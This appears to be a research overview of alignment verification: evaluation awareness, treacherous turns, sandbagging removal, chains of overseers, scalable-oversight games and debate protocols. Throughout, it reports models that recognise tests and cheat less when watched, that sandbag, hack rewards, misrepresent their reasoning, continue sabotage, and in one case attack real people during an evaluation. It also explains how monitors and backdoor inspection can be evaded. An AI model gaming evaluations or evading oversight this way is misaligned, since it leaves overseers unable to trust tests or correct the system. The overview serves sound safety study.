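MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the same position, argues that developers can rely on the trial and error Hubinger described only while models are too weak for a mistake to be a disaster. Many of the problems that matter for a superhuman system do not appear in weaker ones, so developers get no practice solving them. By the time the problems appear, the system may be capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, it would have a reason to do so, because changing its goals would get in the way of achieving its current ones. MIRI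 therefore calls this moment the "first critical try".

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes that it is nearly certain. One of its arguments is that models may keep following instructions as they gain new capabilities. When researchers trained models to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, the models also followed instructions about programming and in other languages. The proposed explanation is that a model already has the concept of following instructions before this training, so a little data is enough to bring out the behaviour.

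Both sides appeal to human evolution. MIRI observes that a taste for sugar and fat guided our ancestors towards good food but misleads people who can buy junk food. The reply is that most people still want children, usually their own, even though contraception lets them avoid having any. Natural selection only loosely resembles neural network training, so neither example is strong evidence about AI.

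The reply's main argument resembles Leike's plan to leave later alignment research to a trusted model, and adds that this divides the large shift into small ones. People need to train an AI on research tasks whose results they can check, and then be able to trust it with similar tasks that would take an expert about a year. That AI would help build a slightly more capable successor, which would do the same. An AI early in this process might already be able to take over, but doing so would require it to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on.

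Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated such a plan in the book. They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to "exceed humanity's geniuses", and that nobody could trust such an AI before the problem was solved. According to the reply, the AI may not need to be that capable, since thousands of copies of an ordinary good researcher might be enough.

If a system's behaviour depends mainly on its task, there is good reason to expect it to behave as before on another year-long research project, because little has changed. But the change may be large, even though the task looks the same, if the system also responds to what it could get away with. People can extend a system's powers gradually, but at some point a takeover attempt that would once have failed would succeed, and all the earlier tests were run before that point.

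Developers could also continue training the system while it is in use, correcting it as new situations arise. UK AISI's safety case for debate relies on this, but only for uses in which no single mistake is a disaster. Continued training can keep the average number of mistakes low, but even a system that makes only three serious mistakes in a million decisions could make one that later training can't undo.

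### What would count as evidence

A commenter thought the reply assumed what it had to prove, and wrote that Claude still cheated on programming tasks about an hour long. People can at least check automatically whether the model has altered a program's tests, but they have no similar way to check whether a change proposed in alignment research makes an AI more obedient or better at escaping oversight. The answer was that a slightly weaker AI would oversee each stronger one, so people would only have to align a system not much smarter than they are. That plan makes the first system even more important, and people would still have to judge its research.

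The same reader objected to treating uncertainty as a reason for moderate odds. The last digit of 139! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139) must be zero because one of the numbers is 10, even though the digit may seem impossible to guess. An argument might settle the question about AI just as firmly. But people who have studied the arguments about AI still disagree, while they agree about the factorial.

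The book's critics consider their best evidence to be how well instruction-following holds up as tasks and circumstances change. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also says that it would count against its view if the first AI agents capable of hard research were already scheming against their developers.

MIRI gives much less weight to good behaviour, because a system can obey when it is convenient and still disobey at other times. Knowing what happens inside the system would be more informative. In his comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky wrote that some idea of what a system was thinking would at least provide "a couple of warning lights", though he expected these to stop working once a system could hide its thoughts.

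The evidence from current models is mixed. The reply's evidence about Claude comes mostly from one person, who posed ethical dilemmas to it and found that it answered much as a trustworthy human would. The Claude agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods in 2026 are a better test, because they had wide freedom in a real research project. Some of them cheated to raise their scores, which supports the reader's worry that good behaviour does not yet carry over reliably to research, even on tasks far shorter than a year. But the agents had no opportunity to do serious harm.

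Researchers can't safely give a system a real chance to take over, so they can only stage one. The result is informative only if the system can't tell that the chance is staged.

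## When the system knows its answers may be checked

In a sandwiching experiment, expert checkers grade a few hundred answers, but people may later rely on many more that nobody has graded. The grades are evidence about those later answers only if the system would have answered the same way without a check. Yudkowsky therefore required that the system not anticipate the expert checkers, who are harder to fool.

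Suppose novices train a model, and tax lawyers then grade its answers to 300 questions from old professional exams. Exam questions include every fact that matters, while real clients ramble and forget things. A model that could tell exam questions from clients' questions might answer the exam carefully and clients carelessly. It would get the same grades as a model that answered both carefully.

### How much a clean record is worth

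If a system gives a seriously wrong answer with probability p each time, independently, the chance that n checks find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, researchers can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value left is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 300 clean checks it is about 1%.

Suppose the system recognised 270 of the 300 as checks and behaved well for that reason. Those 270 would have been clean however badly it behaves at other times, so only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a check. They support a bound of about 10%.

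| Share of checks recognised | Checks that still count, out of 300 | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean record | Clean checks needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 150 | 2% | 600 |
| 90% | 30 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 3 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

The table assumes that the system never mistakes real use for a test. More generally, let a be the share of checks that it takes for real use, and b the share of real cases that it takes for real use. If it misbehaves only when it believes a case is real, and equally often in all such cases, then

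failure rate in use = (b/a) × failure rate in checks

In the example, a is 10% and b is 100%, so the system fails ten times as often in use as in the checks. If a system suspects a test everywhere, a and b are equal and the checks are still a fair sample. The checks become less reliable evidence only when the system can tell them from real use. Researchers can make that harder by making the checks more like real use, or real use more like the checks.

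### Recognising a test

A system may recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. If its behaviour does change, the reason may be ordinary. For example, it may have learned to be careful when a task looks like an exam. A system that deliberately passes checks so that it can do something else later must also have an aim that the checks would obstruct. Most measurements so far concern whether systems recognise tests.

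Leading models now commonly recognise that they may be under evaluation. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

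*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The finding came from Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and the thought may not affect its answer. So the 96% figure for Mythos 5.2 does not mean that only 12 of the 300 checks would count. The figure also lacks a comparison with real use. If the model considers the same possibility in 96% of ordinary conversations, the figure is no evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

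Even so, such suspicions can lead evaluators to discount their own results. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card (its published safety report on the model) on the results. Apollo found no "egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing, but the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much.

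Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to detect whether it recognises that its answers may be checked, so they miss cases where the model doesn't write this down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

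Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the method in the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

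cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how these choices changed, in either direction or size. The objection is a serious one, because a model that is more careful in 43% of tests would get the same score as one that is more reckless in 43% of them. Readers therefore can't use the figure to correct Anthropic's other results.

One small experiment measured the size of the change. It used Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1,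 which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

A test identified as a test in this way would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited a real flaw in the scoring of a task from a different benchmark, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers only one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier post.

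*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these moments worse in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the other direction.

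These two results may be compatible, because peralice's sentence revealed both that there was a test and what it measured. If a model's idea of the purpose matters most, expert checks in a sandwiching experiment are rather vulnerable, because the model can easily guess that experts are grading its answers to find out whether they are right.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models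 from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test is a simulation.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness that they are being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could produce better behaviour in the tests, so repeating the same tests can't distinguish between them. Researchers would have to vary how much the situation looks like a test and see whether the improvement persists.

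### Good behaviour that lasts until the system is strong

Cotra's 2021 post includes an objection to her own proposal. A power-seeking system might be helpful throughout training only because it knows it is in training and has to seem helpful to survive. Once it knows it is no longer in training, it could cause catastrophic harm, which researchers call a treacherous turn. According to the objection, this becomes possible only when systems are very capable in general, so researchers would learn nothing about it in time from experiments on models that merely give better health advice than strangers on the internet.

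A clean record is equally likely from such a system and from a trustworthy one, so seeing one doesn't change the odds of which system we have.

Cotra accepted that this was a weakness of the projects she had suggested, and was very uncertain how relevant they would be to such a system. But she thought it "pretty likely" that smaller versions of the behaviour would appear before the full one. With a better understanding of how neural networks generalise, researchers could look for subjects in which these were especially likely and study them while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She said hardly any other research addressed the problem directly, apart from some theoretical work that might not succeed. She also thought that a significant share of the risk from AI came from more ordinary failures, which experiments like hers were better suited to address.

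There is a good reason to expect smaller versions first, which is that waiting for the right moment takes skill. Suppose a system mistakes one check in 200 for a safe opportunity and misbehaves. The chance that 300 checks catch it at least once is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If it makes this mistake only once in 10,000 checks, the chance falls to 3%. Cotra's reply therefore depends on systems starting to behave this way while they are still bad at it, and on researchers using that period well.

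Some recent findings look like what she had in mind. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and it was significantly more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Researchers can study such behaviour in detail, and AISI did not see it in Opus 4.7. Fable 5.2's cheating also depends on whether the model is told about a test. Neither result requires a long-term plan, though. A model that has learned to take shortcuts wherever they work will take fewer when a prompt suggests that someone is measuring its behaviour.

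A check that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In earlier tests of Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, AISI found no case in which a model sabotaged research because of misaligned aims. It called this encouraging, but noted that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss such attempts. Correcting the problems that checks find adds to the difficulty, because if developers train away every bad tendency the checks reveal, any that remain are ones the checks miss.

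Evidence about a system's aims is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's own alignment assessment. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would also undermine Cotra's reply, because the smaller versions might never appear. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, because a system that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless during them and behave differently afterwards.

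### Training a model to stop holding back

Researchers can also build a small version of the problem. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, did this for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers trained capable models to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover the models' full performance using only weaker AI models as supervisors. This is close to Cotra's set-up, except that the stronger model underperforms on purpose.

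*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests two kinds of training, separately and together. In supervised fine-tuning, the strong model learns to imitate the weak supervisor's solutions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions and is rewarded based on the weak supervision. Imitation alone brought out nearly all of the strong model's ability when the supervisor was only moderately weaker. When the supervisor was much weaker, the model also needed reinforcement learning afterwards to reach its full ability. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage almost always led to reward hacking.

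Copying worse solutions helps a model produce better ones because, according to the researchers, imitation breaks the habit of sandbagging, and reinforcement learning can then build on what the model is able to do. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. If the model never makes a real attempt, reinforcement learning can only strengthen the bad solutions that a weak supervisor accepts.

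All of this worked only if the models could not tell training from deployment. If they could, they could do well in training and go on sandbagging afterwards. The rules "always do your best" and "do your best in training" produce the same answers in training and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first over the second. Better supervisors would not change this, because they too would see only the answers given in training.

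The result is encouraging for models that hold back and can't tell when it matters. But the researchers introduced the sandbagging themselves, and it may be easier to remove than a tendency a system developed on its own and had reason to protect. The three subjects also mostly have answers that can be checked with an answer key or a program, unlike the fuzzy tasks for which people most need weak supervision.

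A straightforward way to make checks resemble real use is to grade answers the system gave in real use. If a firm lets its tax model answer clients as usual and lawyers grade a random sample of the answers a week later, the model can't tell from a question whether its answer will be graded. It may know that some answers are graded, but that only gives it a reason to do well on every question. Developers already use related methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, simulated deployment, and monitoring of both training and the company's own use of its models.

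Random sampling stops working once the system surpasses the experts, because they can't grade some of the answers they draw. A question's difficulty then becomes a clue to whether the answer can be checked. A system that knows more tax law than any lawyer may be able to tell which of its mistakes a lawyer would notice, so a perfect record on questions that lawyers can settle would be weak evidence about its answers to the rest. The condition in the sandbagging study is therefore hardest to meet for tasks that nobody can check, because training has to use tasks that people can check.

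In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) consider a system that acts as though it is being tested unless it is sure that it is not. More realistic tests would not expose such a system, because they would only leave it unsure whether it was being tested. They propose instead making real use look like a safety test, which lowers b in the formula above. This could prevent harm without revealing anything about the system's aims, but only while the system still thinks someone might detect what it does.

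## Strengthening the overseer as the system grows

Most of the conditions Yudkowsky listed are harder to meet when a system is far ahead of its overseer. The main answer is to strengthen the overseer as the system grows. People check one system and use it to help oversee a slightly better one, which then helps with the next, so nobody has to judge a system far beyond what they can follow with help. This works only if individual steps rarely fail and some procedure lets a weaker overseer judge a stronger system at each step.

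### A chain of overseers

Suppose people train a model to find the law that applies to a tax question, and lawyers confirm that it does this well. The lawyers then use it to check a second model, which prepares whole tax returns. With the second model's help, they check a third, which plans a multinational company's taxes ten years ahead. No lawyer could review such a plan alone. They may be able to review it if the second model works through the returns the plan would lead to, but their verdict then depends on the first two models as well as their own judgement.

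Researchers proposed such chains before Cotra proposed sandwiching. *Confirmation bias* traces one version, recursive reward modelling, to a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues. The chain of models that Burns and colleagues tested had no human help, and it improved performance at chess but not at predicting people's preferences.

A step can fail because the new system judges too poorly to oversee the next one, which a test with known answers can reveal. It can also fail because the new system judges well but doesn't report what it finds. This is harder to rule out, since such a system may report its findings whenever it recognises a test.

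### How errors compound

If each step preserves reliability with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that ten steps all do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For twenty steps it is 0.36. To get through ten steps with probability 0.95, each step would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

The 0.95 is an invented figure, and the real success rate could be higher or lower. Noticing failures in time would raise it. Suppose a check catches 80% of failed steps, and developers redo those steps until they pass. About 99% of the accepted steps are then sound, and ten in a row succeed with probability 0.90. But redoing steps until they pass also selects for flawed systems that the check misses, so the check may catch fewer failures the more often developers use it.

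A long chain can be safer than the calculation suggests if its failures share a cause. If 5% of methods have a flaw that ruins every step and the rest never fail, ten steps succeed 95% of the time, the same as a single step. Within a single step, however, shared causes make checking less reliable, because three copies of the same model may all miss the same fault, just as judges with a shared bias do. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that AI supervisors built on the same kind of model as the systems they monitor can inherit those systems' biases and fail together.

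Steps would be less than 0.95 reliable if each were harder to check than the last, which is likely once experts can no longer grade the tasks. An unreliable overseer may also approve unreliable successors, so a failure at the third step could look like success at every later step until someone outside the chain found it.

### Rating overseers against systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to replace invented figures with measured ones. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, which they called the Guard, and a system trying to get past it, which they called Houdini. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles. Each model received two Elo ratings, a measure that comes from chess, with one for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

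p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model was too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game.

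| Game | What the system does | What the overseer does | Whose rating rises faster with general ability | Predicted success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | The villagers discuss who it is and vote | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Picks the right answer | Overseer's | 51.7% |
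| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program | System's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the company's monitor | Overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate and Backdoor Code most closely resemble checking an answer, because the overseer judges a claim or a finished piece of work. Mafia and Wargames involve identifying or containing an opponent, so they provide less evidence about whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

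A judge who guesses at random in Debate is right half of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

All four percentages are also extrapolations from fitted lines to a gap of 400 points, because the models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377. This matters most for Backdoor Code. In the games played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers did better because their backdoors worked more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. That advantage should stop growing once every backdoor works, so the predicted 10% may be too pessimistic for programs of this kind. The researchers also note that real attacks can be much subtler, for example when they are spread across several files.

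### The best number of steps

Engels and colleagues also worked out how many steps a chain should have. In the simplest case, ratings in both roles rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let a be the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. A chain of n equal steps then succeeds with probability

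P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))ⁿ

For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives these results.

| Overseer's lead over an equally able opponent | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 85% |

Shorter steps help at first because each opponent is closer in ability to its overseer. But even if the oversight procedure gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, it still loses to an equally able opponent 9% of the time, so shortening the steps can't remove the risk. Beyond about four steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Without any such advantage, the overseer does best with a single step, and even then it almost always fails. Keeping every step short is therefore not enough, and the procedure must also favour the overseer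 when the two sides are equally able.

When the overseer's lead is very large, the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of general ability. Among the fitted games, Mafia, Debate and Wargames needed more steps for the best result as the ability gap widened. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps, because attackers gained more from added ability than inspectors did. Even with the best number of steps, the predicted chance of success generally fell as the gap widened.

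The researchers played only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes the steps are independent. They told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to be. The approach also assumes that winning the game produces a trustworthy overseer for the next step. An inspector who finds a backdoor has avoided one bad program, but still doesn't have a model that would inspect the next program honestly.

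### Debate between unlimited debaters

Each step of a chain needs a procedure that favours the overseer, and debate has the most developed theory of these procedures. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that two optimal debaters would let a limited judge decide questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below some very large number, say one with 100 digits. Nobody can count them one by one. Alice states a total, along with the totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after about 330 rounds only one number is left. The judge has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Bob can expose any false total this way, so Alice's best strategy is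 to give the true one.

The general theorem concerns judges whose working time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, for example with its square or cube. Such a judge can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a proposed solution without an opponent's help. With a debate of polynomial length between optimal debaters, the judge can handle problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

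Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, because people are not algorithms and no real debater plays optimally. They based their hopes for debate in practice on a separate claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said experiments would have to settle for each setting. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

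### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted, but a debater with limited computing power might know only that the total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem when human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. They found remedies for several other dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater exploited ambiguous words, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater, which didn't know what had been said since. They found no remedy for the problem of the miscounted range, which they called obfuscated arguments.

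For example, a number might be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor.

The dishonest debaters could build similar arguments in ordinary language. They chose a supporting claim that sounded reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being true even if their answer was wrong, then supported that claim with another of the same kind. After many rounds, a debater either was defending something true or had gathered enough false claims to defend almost anything.

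A judge who checks single steps can't easily tell such an argument from an honest one. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95% chance. But if at least 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding an error whenever the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or that survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified either way.

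Experts know many things that they can't easily prove to a layperson. A doctor may recognise an illness from long experience but have to justify the diagnosis with a different kind of argument. If the doctor can't spot errors in that kind of argument, medical knowledge helps little in the debate. The problem affects any method that breaks a hard question into smaller ones, including chains in which assistants answer the parts.

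### Debate between limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring one debater to write out every step of the argument in a form that people could check. The other debater points to one step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step. The honest debater needs a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

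One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she considers its methods clearly flawed, and she states what share of human raters would agree with her, say three quarters. When Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

Because human judgements vary, the proof also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to them. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Although this number is "constant" in the mathematical sense, it is large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Its constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use far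 fewer ratings.

The requirement to write everything out is the more serious limit. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people could check is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. The theorem guarantees only that the result matches those judgements, including any mistakes that most raters share.

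In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to splitting arguments into parts, but Bob now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, his estimate is off by about one percentage point. Alice's reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little by creating confusion.

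The researchers proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot profitably dispute on average. This takes a multiple of Alice's computation that doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find. However, the multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every part that could come up and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρδ of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the claim. An argument that needs all q of its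 parts to be true has ρ = q.

The procedure rejects a correct argument if it is unstable. People then lose a true answer, which is better than accepting a false one. The theorem does not show how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments that an AI can find. The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision.

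Even when both assumptions hold, the training signal may be weak. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. With ρ = 4 and ten splits, that is about a four-millionth of a point, whereas she can win or lose about one point in a single debate. Practical training would need arguments with few splits, a ρ close to 1, or an actual advantage much larger than the guaranteed one.

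### Checking a single system

Debate also needs one debater to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) find this assumption particularly concerning because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting. They studied procedures in which the judge questions only one system.

No efficient procedure of this kind can cover every question, because if a conclusion depends on many human judgements all being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore considered robust conclusions, which stay the same even if up to a share ε of the judgements change. If a robust conclusion is false, more than a share ε of the judgements behind it must be false, and a random sample of a few times 1/ε judgements will probably include a false one. The same calculation applies to the argument with 100 wrong steps in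 1,000. Robustness also gives some protection against systematic errors by human judges, as long as those errors affect no more than a share ε of the judgements.

A system might still adapt its answers to the questions it has already heard. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by saving the system's state, which whoever runs an AI can do. The judge asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it has to answer as if it had settled every answer in advance. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge does not restore.

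In a test where a simple image classifier stood in for the human judge, the procedure needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's judgements. Calculating the largest case directly would have taken 67 million. But someone first has to write the task as an exact computation that calls for human judgement at specified points. This may be possible for checking hundreds of pages of company records against a list of laws, one of the paper's examples, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for a research project.

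### How much debate helps AI judges

Experiments with AI judges have produced weaker results than the theory might suggest. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, without training any model to debate. Debate helped little when the judge could see all the text.

The same experiments were more encouraging when the AI chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, they accepted right answers a little less often and rejected wrong ones much more often. Training on the debate verdicts would therefore reinforce fewer of a system's existing mistakes. Judges also became modestly more accurate as debaters became stronger, which a chain of overseers requires. The main debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now an old model.

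*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate with newer models in May 2026. One copy of the stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a second copy was then free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right, and the researchers checked its verdicts with test programs and the puzzles' answer key. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

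The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how much debate improved the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in the judge's score | Judge's own checking, consultancy and debate |
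|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% and 53% |

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones only in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the judge also tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. The judges in the successful pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, so training would reinforce fewer of them.

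Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A single critique would therefore be a more efficient way to help an overseer at each step of a chain. The two copies of the debater did more computing than the lone consultant, but adding a second consultant in the programming pairings did not produce the same gain.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain depended on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers also did not train any models on the verdicts. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics learned to exploit their judge unless the rules limited them.

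The size of the capability gap did not predict where debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 percentage points fewer puzzles than its debater and gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B was only nine points behind on code and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it adds to the evidence that a small gap between overseer and system isn't necessarily safe.

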